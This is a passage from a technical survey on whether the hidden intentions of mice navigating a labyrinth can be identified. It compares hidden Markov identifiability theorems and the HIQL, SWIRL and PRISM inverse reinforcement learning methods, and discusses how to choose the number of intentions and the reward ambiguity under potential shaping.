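Stationarity is doubtful for a thirsty mouse that has just entered a maze. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) proves identifiability from three observations for its own model without assuming stationarity, but every hidden state must have a positive probability at the start. Alexandrovich and colleagues allow any starting distribution, including one that excludes some intentions, if the observer knows the distribution of much longer windows of consecutive outputs. Their formula gives a window of 11 outputs for two hidden states and 36 for three.

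### Three intentions and two actions

The theorem of Gassiat and colleagues cannot cover three intentions at a left-or-right junction, because three left-or-right policies are never linearly independent.

With three intentions, this setting has nine unknowns: three left-probabilities and six switching probabilities. Three consecutive choices by a stationary mouse give only four independent frequencies, four choices give eight, and five give sixteen. Allman and colleagues prove that five choices are enough for almost all parameter values. They treat the middle choice as one view, the two choices before it as a second, and the two after it as a third, which gives the same ranks of 3, 3 and 2 as five choices under one fixed intention.

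If the mouse with a third intention, exploring, goes left with probability 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5 depending on its intention, keeps that intention with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches to either of the other two with equal probability, then five consecutive choices determine all nine numbers, so this mouse is not one of the exceptions. Alexandrovich and colleagues give a result that does not rely on "almost all". It requires only that the output distributions all differ and that the chain is stationary, has full rank and keeps returning to every hidden state without a fixed period, but it needs 2K + 1 consecutive outputs.

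| Result | Condition on the left-probabilities | Consecutive choices, two intentions | Consecutive choices, three intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gassiat and colleagues | linearly independent | 3 | condition cannot hold |
| Allman and colleagues | almost any values | 3 | 5 |
| Alexandrovich and colleagues | all different | 5 | 7 |

The window of choices can be shorter when more actions are available. In the theorem of Allman and colleagues, 2k + 1 consecutive choices among κ actions are enough for K intentions if the binomial coefficient C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) is at least K. With four actions, five choices are enough for up to ten intentions, whereas with two actions the theorem requires nineteen.

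### When an action changes the situation

In these theorems, the output depends only on the hidden state. A mouse's action also depends on its location, and the action helps determine its next location. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) finds that similar conditions carry over when observed outside variables influence the model's binary outputs. But a mouse's location is not an outside variable, because it results from the mouse's own earlier actions.

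If the environment is random enough for different actions to lead through the same sequence of states, the analyst can still hold the states fixed and divide out the transition probabilities. Three steps are then enough, provided that Λ has full rank, every intention can occur at the start of the window, and the policies are linearly independent at each of the three states. This approach fails in the labyrinth, as it does for whole demonstrations. It also fails in a task where mice choose repeatedly between two water spouts. Zhu and colleagues fitted three intentions to this task, using a state that records the last three choices and outcomes, so a different choice always produces a different state. The policies are also linearly dependent, because there are three intentions and only two actions.

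Economists face the same problem when a decision-maker's hidden circumstances change over time. Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum proved in 2012 that the joint law of motion of an observed and a hidden variable can be identified from four consecutive observations if the process is stationary, and from five otherwise. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for records of states and actions. Under its conditions, four consecutive observations determine the hidden factor up to an invertible transformation, which for a finite list of intentions is a relabelling.

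The argument compares two possible values u and v of one observation with two possible values x and y of the next. Let M(x, u) be the matrix that gives, for each observation before u, the probability that x and then each possible later observation follow. In the product M(x, u) M(y, u)⁻¹ M(y, v) M(x, v)⁻¹, almost everything cancels, and the eigenvalues are

k(z) = p(x | u, z) p(y | v, z) / [p(y | u, z) p(x | v, z)]

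Each hidden value z has one eigenvalue. The eigenvectors separate the hidden values if all the eigenvalues differ, but that comparison cannot separate two hidden values that share an eigenvalue.

Feng and colleagues say the requirement is typically met in reinforcement learning, and they check it on simulated robots in changing wind, where the hidden factor alters the environment's transitions. The requirement fails when the hidden factor is an intention and each observation consists of a state and an action. The probability of moving from u to x = (s, a) is then π(a | s, z) times the environment's probability of reaching s, which is the same for every intention. Each policy term appears once in the numerator of k(z) and once in the denominator, so the terms cancel and k(z) is the same for all intentions. Bunting similarly remarks that Hu and Shum's theorem cannot separate permanent types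 using choices alone, because it requires the types to differ in their state transitions.

Recording only the nodes of the labyrinth partly avoids this problem. Then p(x | u, z) is the probability that a mouse with intention z goes from node u to node x, which does vary with the intention. The comparison requires two nodes that can each follow both u and v. In a branching maze without loops, this happens only at two neighbouring junctions where the mouse sometimes stays put, so k(z) compares staying at the two junctions with crossing between them. The policies must also be linearly independent at both junctions, and the direction the mouse came from must be informative enough about its present intention. Even then, the water and home intentions have equal k at that pair of junctions if one policy is the mirror image of the other.

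### Recent theorems for continuous systems

*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) proves identifiability under much more flexible switching when the observations are continuous. It covers systems in which each observation is a nonlinear function of several earlier ones plus Gaussian noise, with a different function in each hidden regime. The proof treats every possible sequence of regimes as one component of a large mixture and shows that these components are linearly independent. This identifies the number of regimes and the dynamics of each, with no assumption about how one regime follows another.

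In *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) let the switching probabilities depend on the system's previous position. Their proof uses K histories that end at the same point, each of which makes a different regime more likely than all the others combined. The forecasts from that point are then K linearly independent mixtures of the K regime distributions, so any two sets of regime distributions that explain the data must be related by an invertible linear map. Because the regimes are Gaussian and their variances satisfy a further condition, this map can only relabel them. To guarantee that suitable histories exist, the theorem requires each regime to persist with probability above one half in some region and to fit some stretches of data clearly better than the other regimes do.

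Only the first half of this argument carries over to a finite set of actions. In the mouse example with q = 0.9 and left-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the next turn is left with probability 0.805 after two left turns in a row and 0.195 after two right turns. No run of left turns raises the forecast above about 0.81, because the mouse may have switched intentions since its last turn. The forecasts show that the mouse follows at least two policies, but the left-probabilities of those policies lie outside the range of the forecasts. Recovering the policies requires a rule for how past behaviour changes the odds of each intention, and the three estimators below differ mainly in that rule.

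### HIQL: a Markov chain of intentions

Zhu and colleagues call their method hierarchical inverse Q-learning, or HIQL. Like the methods that cluster whole demonstrations, it alternates between weighting the data and refitting the rewards, but it assigns weights to single steps. It computes these weights with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which passes through each trajectory forward and backward. For each step and intention, the forward pass computes the joint probability of that intention and the behaviour so far, and the backward pass computes the probability of the later behaviour given that intention. The weight is the product of these two probabilities, rescaled so that the weights at each step add up to one.

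Suppose the mouse with q = 0.9 goes left, right, left. The right turn alone gives a 10 percent probability that the mouse wanted water at the second step. Including the left turn before it raises this to 34 percent, and also including the left turn after it raises it to 70 percent. The algorithm therefore classifies the right turn as a probable mistake by a mouse that wanted water.

Refitting sets the starting probabilities to the average weights at the first step. The new entry of Λ for a change from intention i to intention j is the expected number of such changes, divided by the expected number of steps at which the mouse held i and could have changed. To refit each reward, the method samples steps in proportion to their weights and solves a system of linear equations for a reward that explains the chosen actions. Zhu and colleagues start Λ close to a table with 0.95 on its diagonal, run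 the procedure from ten random starting points, and keep the fit with the best held-out log-likelihood.

HIQL meets the hidden Markov theorem's assumptions that the intentions form a Markov chain and that K is fixed beforehand. It does not force Λ to have full rank or the policies to be linearly independent, and starting from a persistent Λ does not constrain the final estimate. The theorem does not apply directly to the labyrinth, although the node-only comparison offers a narrow substitute. One of HIQL's own tests also departs from the Markov chain assumption, because the simulated agent's switching depends on location, with goal changes occurring mainly when it hits a barrier.

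Zhu and colleagues prove that each refitting step in their procedure splits into separate problems for the starting probabilities, for Λ and for each reward. This result holds for every Λ, including one with identical rows, for which the averaged-policy argument rules out recovery, so it does not establish identifiability. Like EM for whole demonstrations, the procedure can stop at any of several equally good fits, so an analyst would learn more from comparing all the restarts that reach nearly the same likelihood than from keeping only the best one.

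### SWIRL: switching that depends on location

Ke and colleagues' SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning) extends HIQL with the location-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards introduced earlier. Each node has its own Λ, and the reward can depend on the last L locations. The forward and backward passes work as before but use the current node's Λ. To refit the rewards, the method computes long-run values in 100 rounds and adjusts each reward using the gradient of the likelihood, backpropagated through every round.

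The identifiability conditions are harder to meet when switching depends on location. Without further restrictions, a model with three intentions has six free switching probabilities at every node, or 762 across the labyrinth, compared with six in total for HIQL. The table of switching probabilities at any node could lack full rank. The node-only comparison no longer works, because the previous node now affects the next move through the switching probabilities as well as through the mouse's position. The theorem of Balsells-Rodas and colleagues allows this kind of switching, but its proof depends on Gaussian dynamics. SWIRL also does not require intentions to persist with a probability above one half.

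Memory in the reward adds another ambiguity. When a mouse leaves the port after drinking, it may have switched to wanting to go home, or it may still have the water intention, with a reward that favours leaving once it has drunk. If the reward may depend on the whole history, one intention can reproduce any switching model. This is because the switching model's probabilities for the next action after each history form a policy over histories, which is the softmax policy of some reward. SWIRL can therefore separate switching from memory only by keeping L small. But if the mouse's true memory is longer than L, the model has to represent the remainder as changes of intention. This concern applies to the labyrinth because Ke and colleagues found that models with memories of three and four locations predicted the mice's behaviour better than their main model, which uses two. Their derivation shows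 how to fit the model for any chosen L, but not whether the fitted intentions are the only ones possible.

### PRISM: a recurrent network assigns the intentions

PRISM, the Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model of Sheng and colleagues, replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every intention. The method multiplies each of these by the probability that intention's policy gives the observed action, then rescales the products to obtain the weights. It then trains the network to match the weights and refits each reward to the weighted steps. For the labyrinth, the method adds penalties for rapid changes in the network's output.

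PRISM assumes that, given the observed record, the intentions at different steps are independent, so it has no backward pass. The computation needed for the weights therefore grows in proportion to K instead of K², but later behaviour cannot revise an earlier assignment. For the mouse that went left, right, left, a network whose forecasts matched those of the Markov chain would leave the probability of water at the second step at 34 percent, whereas HIQL raises it to 70 percent.

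The network can capture gradual influences that a Markov chain misses, such as frustration that builds up over repeated obstacles. But its flexibility brings back the averaged-policy problem. If the network's only inputs are the past and the current location, the data at each step reveal an average of the policies, with weights that the network can set separately for each history. For the mouse with left-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, every forecast probability of a left turn lies between about 0.19 and 0.81. A model with left-probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 can produce the same forecasts if the network adjusts the weights, for example by setting the probability of water after one left turn to 0.87 instead of 0.82. In a Markov chain, the policies and Λ determine how each action changes the odds of the intentions, which rules out such substitutes. PRISM has no corresponding rule. Its policies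 would be unique if, for every intention and location, some history made that intention certain, but the model does not guarantee this.

A flexible enough network could even swap intentions from one node to the next, so that a single fitted reward described water-seeking in one corridor and homing in another. The network's size, starting values and smoothness penalties make this less likely, but the analyst chooses them. Sheng and colleagues prove that their refitting step separates exactly into one problem for the network and one for each reward, which is again a result about fitting.

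In the maze and gridworld experiments, Sheng and colleagues give the network the current action as an input, so it can assign a left turn to water and a right turn to home. If the probability of turning left is 0.9 under the water intention and 0.1 under the home intention, each turn receives a score of 0.9, and the two scores add up to 1.8. These scores are therefore not a probability distribution over actions. Identifiability is a property of distributions, so the question of uniqueness arises only if the network assigns intentions before it receives the action they are meant to explain.

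## Deciding how many intentions there are and how they change

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all require the analyst to choose the number of intentions, K, before fitting. For the ten thirsty mice in the labyrinth, researchers have settled on different numbers:

| Method | Data | How the reward changes | Number reported | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL (Ashwood and colleagues) | 200 short, similar paths | weights on fixed maps drift | 2 maps: water, home | held-out fit levels off |
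| HIQL (Zhu and colleagues) | the same 200 paths | Markov chain of intentions | 2: thirsty, tired | lowest value of an information criterion |
| SWIRL (Ke and colleagues) | 238 sequences of 500 steps | switching depends on location | 3: water, home, explore | fit levels off beyond 4; 3 shown for simplicity |
| PRISM (Sheng and colleagues) | the same 238 sequences | a recurrent network assigns intentions | 3: water, home, explore | two known goals plus exploration; smaller gains after 3 |

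The difference between finding two and three intentions probably comes more from the data than from the methods. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar paths, and this also removed roughly the first 25 paths of each mouse. Most of the remaining paths were trips to the water port and back, with home becoming more rewarding than water after about six seconds. An exploring mouse takes paths that resemble few others, so the clustering probably discarded much of the exploration before the intentions were counted. Ke and colleagues divided the raw recordings into segments. This gave them 119,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 in the clustered paths, and exploration appeared as a third intention.

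Components added beyond the reported number mostly repeated existing ones. In dynamic IRL, a third map duplicated the water map. In SWIRL, adding a fourth intention split exploration into two intentions with similar reward maps.

### Which scores are comparable

Held-out log-likelihoods can be compared only within each pair of methods that used the same data. Even then, the comparison is not quite fair, because Zhu and colleagues chose among HIQL's ten random starts by their scores on the test paths. They therefore used the same paths to select the fit and to evaluate it.

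Sheng and colleagues report a score of −0.65 per step for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL, which correspond to typical probabilities of 52 and 48 percent for the action the mouse took. The SWIRL score measures true forecasts because it comes from the forward pass, which predicts each step from the steps before it. The PRISM score may not, because PRISM's network takes the current action as an input when it assigns the intention.

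This affects the choice of K as well as the comparison with SWIRL. PRISM's held-out score keeps rising up to six intentions, the largest number tested, in both the labyrinth and BridgeData V2. BridgeData V2 contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and Sheng and colleagues sorted its camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions.

| K | Labyrinth score | Gain over K = 1 | Robot score | Gain over K = 1 | log K |
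|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | – | −2.522 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 | −1.813 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.224 | −1.430 | 1.092 | 1.099 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.284 | −1.166 | 1.356 | 1.386 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.325 | −0.969 | 1.553 | 1.609 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.349 | −0.824 | 1.698 | 1.792 |

Sheng and colleagues say the labyrinth score plateaus at K = 4, although it keeps improving by smaller amounts after that. They see no plateau on the robot data, where they show four intentions (approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling) because the segments become too brief to interpret with five or more.

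They do not give a formula for the test score. The nearest quantity in their derivation is the sum that normalises the intention weights:

Σₖ fₖ(sₜ, aₜ) πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here fₖ is the probability the network assigns to intention k. Because fₖ depends on the action, the scores for all the actions can add up to as much as K, rather than to one as probabilities would. Dividing the scores by K would make them a valid forecast, so the log score can exceed that of the best possible forecast by up to log K.

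An arm with a single unchanging goal could produce this entire gain. Suppose its actions fall into K groups that are equally probable in every state. The model can restrict intention k to the actions in group k, making each of them K times as probable as in the arm's real policy, and the network can output the group that contains the current action. Every action then receives K times its true probability, so the average score rises by exactly log K.

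The gains on the robot data follow log K closely. (At K = 2 the gain slightly exceeds log 2, which is possible because the single-intention fit need not be the best forecast.) A genuine forecast could gain about log K only if the next intention could nearly always be predicted from the past. That is hard to reconcile with the very brief segments at K = 5 and 6, since every unpredictable change lowers a forecast's score. The robot scores are therefore weak evidence for four intentions and even weaker evidence for six.

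This diagnosis is uncertain because Sheng and colleagues also say that in visual tasks the network's input may be the output of an image encoder. The score would still be inflated if it used intention weights computed after the action. The coherent segments are also inconclusive, because an arm's movements change little from one frame to the next, so grouping frames by the current movement would produce coherent segments too. A closing gripper is enough to identify "grasping".

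In the labyrinth the gains are much smaller than log K. One likely reason is the penalty on rapid changes in the network's output, which Sheng and colleagues did not use on the robot data. But with three intentions the current action could still add up to 1.10 to the score, far more than PRISM's lead of 0.08 over SWIRL. The comparison would be fair if the network received the previous action instead of the current one, and if the score were computed before the current action enters the weights.

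### A lower bound on the number, but no upper bound

The data can show that there are at least a certain number of intentions. Kasahara and Shimotsu proposed a way to do this in 2014, using two observations that are independent once the intention is fixed. Arrange the probabilities of each pair of outcomes in a table:

M(i, j) = Σ_z ρ(z) p_z(i) q_z(j)

Each intention contributes a table of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The rank of M therefore cannot exceed K. In a finite sample, noise gives almost any table full rank, so the analyst tests whether the rank could be one, then two, and so on, and stops at the first value the test does not reject.

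For the two-intention mouse that keeps its intention with probability 0.9, the table for two neighbouring choices is:

| | Then left | Then right |
|---|---|---|
| First left | 0.378 | 0.122 |
| First right | 0.122 | 0.378 |

If the rank were one, the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. The products are 0.143 and 0.015, so one intention can't explain the choices of a mouse without memory. A table with two rows can't have rank three, so it can never show that there are three intentions, but a table of the last two choices against the next two can. For the earlier mouse with a third intention, exploring, that table has rank three.

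Data cannot put an upper bound on the number of intentions, because an analyst can always duplicate an intention and divide its share between the copies without changing any prediction. Suppose a person follows any rule to pick one item from every possible menu drawn from n items. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proved in 2002 that n − 1 orderings are enough to make every pick the best item on its menu according to at least one of the orderings.

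To prove this, let a be an item that the person does not pick from the full menu. For every other item x, write an ordering with x first and a second. If the person picks x from some menu, the ordering for x explains the pick. If the person picks a, the menu must lack some item x, and the ordering for that x makes a the best item available.

The orderings can explain everything because nothing restricts which ordering applies to which menu. A switching model has the same weakness if nothing restricts its mixing law. If the model had one intention for each of the four actions in the maze, and each almost always produced its own action, a network that took the current action as input could score almost perfectly on any recording.

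Assuming a small number of orderings limits the behaviour that can be explained when the menus vary. With ten items, two orderings can explain fewer than one in 10³⁷⁰ of the possible rules for choosing from every menu. It is therefore useful to ask how few intentions suffice under a stated restriction on how they change.

### Information criteria

A common way to answer it is to penalise each additional parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

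BIC = p log n − 2 log L

where p is the number of free parameters, n the number of observations and L the maximised likelihood. The analyst chooses the K with the lowest BIC. Akaike's criterion, AIC, replaces log n with 2 and so penalises parameters less in all but the smallest samples.

The number of intentions selected depends heavily on the amount of data. If a new intention can have any policy at each of the 127 four-action nodes, it adds 127 × 3 = 381 parameters. With the 4,000 decisions in the clustered paths, adding it improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 0.40 per decision. With the 119,000 steps of the raw sequences, the threshold is about 0.02. The AIC threshold on the clustered paths is about 0.10. A third intention that raised the log-likelihood by 0.2 per decision would thus be rejected under BIC but accepted under AIC on the clustered paths, and easily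 accepted under both on the raw sequences. The selection of two intentions in HIQL is therefore partly a result of how little data remained after clustering.

BIC also relies on an approximation that fails when a model has too many intentions. If the true share of an extra intention is zero, its reward can take any value without affecting the likelihood. The standard derivation assumes that the data determine every parameter, so BIC's penalty may be wrong when we compare a model with the correct number of intentions to one with more.

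In the task with two water spouts, BIC did not determine the number of intentions, K. Zhu and colleagues considered both two and three reasonable, and chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. They argue that setting K by hand lets researchers choose how finely to distinguish intentions. This is a sensible way to describe behaviour at a useful level of detail, but it does not show how many goals the mice had.

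### How a wrong reward model creates extra intentions

Suppose a thirsty mouse next to the water port enters it with probability 0.9 if it has not just drunk and 0.1 if it has. The mouse has one goal throughout, and its behaviour changes only because of the 90-second rule. A model with a single reward and no memory must assign one probability of entering, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Adding a second intention lets the model reproduce both probabilities, and an analyst might name the two intentions "water" and "leave".

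Held-out log-likelihood does not reveal the mistake, because the extra intention also improves predictions on new data. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise, but the error here is attributing a real pattern to the wrong cause.

More data makes the problem worse. As the recording grows, the improvement per step from the false intention stays about the same, while the improvement that BIC requires shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. With a long enough recording, selecting by BIC will add the false intention, and may then add others that correct smaller errors in the reward model. The labyrinth sequences are already long enough for this to be a concern. PRISM's training score rises by 0.056, 0.044 and 0.025 as K goes from three to six. Each gain exceeds the roughly 0.02 that a new policy would need, though the score may not be a true likelihood.

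Results from Ke and colleagues fit this explanation. When they let the reward depend on the previous location as well as the current one, the inferred segments became longer and many rapid switches disappeared. The simpler versions of their model had also produced "water" segments in which the mouse never visited the port. So some of the apparent changes of goal probably appeared because the simpler versions could not represent memory.

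The order in which an analyst chooses the parts of the model therefore matters. For the two-spout task, Zhu and colleagues chose the three-step history using a single intention, then varied K. If they had chosen K first, with a shorter history, extra intentions could have taken the place of the missing memory. Their order has the opposite risk, because in a single-intention model past choices may stand in for a hidden intention and so make the memory look longer than it is. Fitting the model over a grid of history lengths and values of K would show whether one can substitute for the other.

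### Sudden or gradual change

The number of intentions also depends on whether goals change abruptly. If thirst fades smoothly from 1 to 0, a model with K fixed levels can approximate it in steps with an error of at most 1/(2K), or about 0.17 for three levels and 0.08 for six. Each added level reduces this error, so a fit that keeps improving slowly as K increases may mean that the goal changes gradually, with no separate stages to count.

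Zhu and colleagues argue that intentions change in steps. On the clustered labyrinth paths, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL, and it had a lower BIC whenever the models had more than one intention or map. HIQL also did better on a simulated 5 × 5 grid in which the agent switched intentions abruptly. Letting the weights in dynamic IRL change faster made little difference there.

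However, the two methods differ in how they assign rewards as well as in how they model change. HIQL gives each action in each state its own reward, whereas dynamic IRL gives one reward per state. On the simulated grid, HIQL already did better when both methods had a single intention, so part of its advantage does not come from switching.

Dynamic IRL also uses the same weights at a given second for every path, whereas HIQL lets each path switch at its own time. Suppose every mouse changes abruptly from seeking water to going home, but at times spread evenly between the fourth and eighth seconds. The share of mice still seeking water then falls linearly over those four seconds, and shared weights can capture only this average. Shared weights would also fit badly if each mouse changed gradually but at its own pace. HIQL's advantage could therefore come from allowing differences in timing between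 paths. A cleaner test would give each path its own weights, use the same kind of reward in both models, and vary only whether the weights drift or jump.

A more recent paper, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), argues for gradual change. It describes behaviour as a blend of "motifs", which are learned features of states and actions, with weights that can drift over time. In recordings of freely moving mice at 30 frames per second, its model distinguished real pairings of posture and movement from mismatched ones better than three alternatives, including one that assigns a single behavioural label to each moment.

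This supports gradual change in movement but does not show that goals change gradually, because a mouse can turn smoothly while wanting the same thing throughout, and Wang and colleagues did not infer rewards from these recordings. For the labyrinth, they first used an existing segmentation method to divide the paths into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, so their analysis cannot provide independent evidence for three intentions or for gradual change between them. Most of the motifs they found in the labyrinth had large weights in only one of the three modes.

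### One objective with memory

Memory can also produce the same pattern of neighbouring choices without any switching. Suppose a mouse has a single objective whose reward depends on its last turn, so that it repeats that turn with probability 0.756. It turns left twice in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.756 = 0.378, the same as the mouse that switches between two intentions. The whole table of neighbouring choices is the same for both mice, so its rank of two does not prove that there are two intentions unless the analyst rules out memory.

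Three choices in a row do distinguish these two mice. The mouse with one-step memory turns left three times with probability 0.5 × 0.756² = 0.286, compared with 0.304 for the switching mouse. A second left turn makes it more likely that the switching mouse holds the intention that favours left, and therefore that it will turn left again. The next choice of the mouse with one-step memory depends only on its last turn, so a second left turn in a row has no such effect.

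A mouse that remembers two turns can match all the three-choice frequencies, and the first difference then appears with four choices:

| Probability of | Switching between two intentions | One-step memory | Two-step memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| two left turns in a row | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| three left turns in a row | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.304 |
| four left turns in a row | 0.247 | 0.216 | 0.245 |

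An observer using only the frequency of three left turns needs about 2,500 separate records to distinguish switching from one-step memory at two standard errors. Distinguishing switching from two-step memory by the frequency of four left turns takes about 240,000 records. With unlimited memory, a single objective reproduces the switching behaviour exactly, so no amount of data can separate the two explanations.

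The balance between switching and memory varies with the data. In the labyrinth, longer memories improved SWIRL's forecasts but left the inferred segments much the same. This suggests that the mice's behaviour involves both switching and memory, at least within SWIRL's assumptions. Ke and colleagues also studied mice moving freely in an empty arena, and reduced the recordings to nine types of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing. There, adding memory to the reward made forecasts worse, and the fit levelled off at five intentions. But they had merged consecutive identical behaviours into one step, so the previous step could be a short or a long time in the past, which they suggest made real memory harder to detect.

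### Reward machines

A reward machine represents an objective with memory as a small diagram of nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow shows which node comes next when the agent observes a given event. The reward depends on the current node and the event. For a thirsty mouse, one node could mean "has not drunk recently" and another "has just drunk", with a visit to the port moving the mouse from the first to the second. The starting node and the sequence of events fully determine the current node, whereas an intention in a Markov chain changes at random.

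Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, examine how much of a reward machine an observer can recover without seeing its rewards or nodes. The observer knows the environment, sees the event label attached to each state, and knows exactly how the agent's softmax policy depends on the labels so far. If two label histories lead to different action probabilities in the same state, they must lead to different nodes. The method collects all such pairs and searches for a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes, starting with one node and adding more until such a machine exists. It then infers rewards for that machine.

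The machine it finds is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that both produce the same behaviour after every possible history in that environment. This guarantee requires an upper limit u on the number of nodes, and label histories of length |S|u², where |S| is the number of states. This length is enough because two candidate machines running side by side in the environment have at most |S|u² joint situations. Any longer history must repeat one, so removing the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation.

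For the labyrinth with at most three nodes, the required length would be 127 × 9 = 1,143, more than twice the length of the sequences that Ke and colleagues used. Much shorter histories are often enough, though. In a simulated patrol task with 16 locations and four nodes, the bound is 256, but histories of length six were enough to recover the machine's structure up to the names of its nodes.

These results assume exact knowledge of the policy, and Shehab and colleagues leave finite samples to future work. The difficulty resembles that of counting intentions. With estimated action probabilities, almost any two histories appear to differ slightly, and treating every difference as real would produce a new node for each history. Even without noise, a hidden Markov chain produces many nodes. The switching mouse goes left with probability 0.756 after one left turn, 0.805 after two and 0.811 after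 three, and this keeps changing slightly with each further turn. No finite machine reproduces this sequence exactly, but one with a few nodes comes close.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) work with finite demonstrations instead. They search for the most plausible reward machine by making random changes to a candidate, with a prior that favours simple machines. In three small simulated grids, an agent trained on the inferred reward earned at least as much true reward as the noisy demonstrator. But they gave the method the correct number of nodes and the possible reward values, so the experiments do not test whether it can find the number of nodes itself.

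Choosing the smallest machine that fits the behaviour can also give the wrong number of nodes. In one example from Shehab and colleagues, a robot must stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 forever, and if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives a smaller immediate reward and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The true machine has four nodes, with different rewards after success and failure. But with histories of up to eight labels, a three-node machine also fits the behaviour, as do more than 1,000 four-node structures.

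## From each intention's policy to its reward

Suppose the analyst now knows how many intentions there are and has the exact component policy for each. For any one of these policies, the softmax formula gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q(s, a) and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The analyst knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V gives a reward that produces π. If we choose any number V(s) for each state and compute r from the formula, then r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) equals log π(a | s) + V(s). The action probabilities sum to one, so summing the exponentials of these quantities over actions and taking the log gives V(s). The chosen V therefore satisfies the equation that defines the long-run values for this reward. Kang proves that this equation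 has only one bounded solution, so V is the agent's value function and π is its softmax policy.

A labyrinth with 127 nodes and four actions has 508 rewards, one for each action at each node. The policy determines three independent probabilities per node, or 381 numbers, which leaves 127 unknowns, one value of V per node. Changing V changes the reward by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between the two versions of V. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for a softmax agent in one known environment when the reward is unrestricted. Each of K intentions has its own free V, so three intentions leave 381 unknowns, however long the recording is.

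The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives r(s, a) = log π(a | s). An agent with this reward would act the same way even if it ignored the future. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

### Subtracting one reward map from another

Subtracting a fitted "home" reward map from a fitted "water" reward map can mislead about how the two goals differ. An example is a mouse with only two locations, a nest and a water port. In each location it can stay or move to the other, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. At the nest, it moves with probability 0.8 under the water intention and 0.2 under the home intention. At the port, it moves with probability 0.5 under both.

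The table compares two home rewards that produce the same behaviour. One uses V = 0 everywhere, and the other uses V = −1.54 at the port and V = 0 at the nest. The water reward uses V = 0 everywhere.

| Place and action | Water reward | Home reward, V = 0 | Home minus water | Home reward, other V | Home minus water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nest, stay | −1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| nest, move | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.39 | −0.22 | 0 |
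| port, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.15 |
| port, move | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −2.23 | −1.54 |

With V = 0, the intentions seem to differ only at the nest. The other V puts the largest difference at the port, where a mouse that wants to go home appears to dislike leaving. Because the mouse behaves identically at the port under both intentions, that difference comes entirely from the choice of V. Using V = 0 for both maps makes the comparison repeatable, but it then gives only the logarithm of a ratio of action probabilities.

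Changing V adds the same amount to the total discounted reward of any two routes with the same start, end and length, so the difference between them does not depend on V. For example, over two steps from nest to nest, the mouse can stay put twice or visit the port and return. Staying is worth 1.81 more than the trip under the home intention, whichever home reward in the table we use, while the trip is worth 2.21 more than staying under the water intention. Comparing these preferences over routes is a safer way to describe how the intentions differ, but comparing their sizes assumes that the mouse is equally consistent under both intentions.

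Software can also fix the choice of V implicitly. The linear equations that Zhu and colleagues solve in HIQL relate each action's reward to the average reward of the other actions at the same node. Adding a constant to all the rewards at a node leaves these equations satisfied, so they have infinitely many solutions. A standard least-squares routine returns the smallest one, in which the rewards at every node average zero. If the mouse enjoys being at the port, whatever it does there, the resulting reward map cannot show a high average reward at the port and instead places the reward on the moves that lead there.

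### An agent that expects its goal to change

So far, the mouse has computed its long-run values as though its present intention would last. An anticipating agent knows that its intention may change, so it averages over the next intention as well as the next state:

Q(s, a, z) = r(s, a, z) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ Λ(z′ | z) V(s′, z′)

This agent values later rewards as its later intentions will value them. (An agent that foresaw the change but judged the future by its present goal would need a different equation.) Rearranging as before gives

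r(s, a, z) = log π(a | s, z) + V(s, z) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_z′ Λ(z′ | z) V(s′, z′)

If we treat each combination of state and intention as one larger state, the theorem of Cao and colleagues applies again. There are still K free functions, but each can now affect the rewards inferred for other intentions. For example, changing V for the home intention also changes the inferred reward for the water intention, because a mouse seeking water may soon want to go home.

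To measure the effect of a wrong assumption, suppose the reward depends only on where the mouse is. Under the water intention, the port is worth 2 more than the nest, and under the home intention it is worth 2 less. The mouse can reach the same two places from either one, so V at the port exceeds V at the nest by exactly the difference in reward. If the mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.9, its log-odds of heading for the port when it wants water are

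0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2) = 1.44

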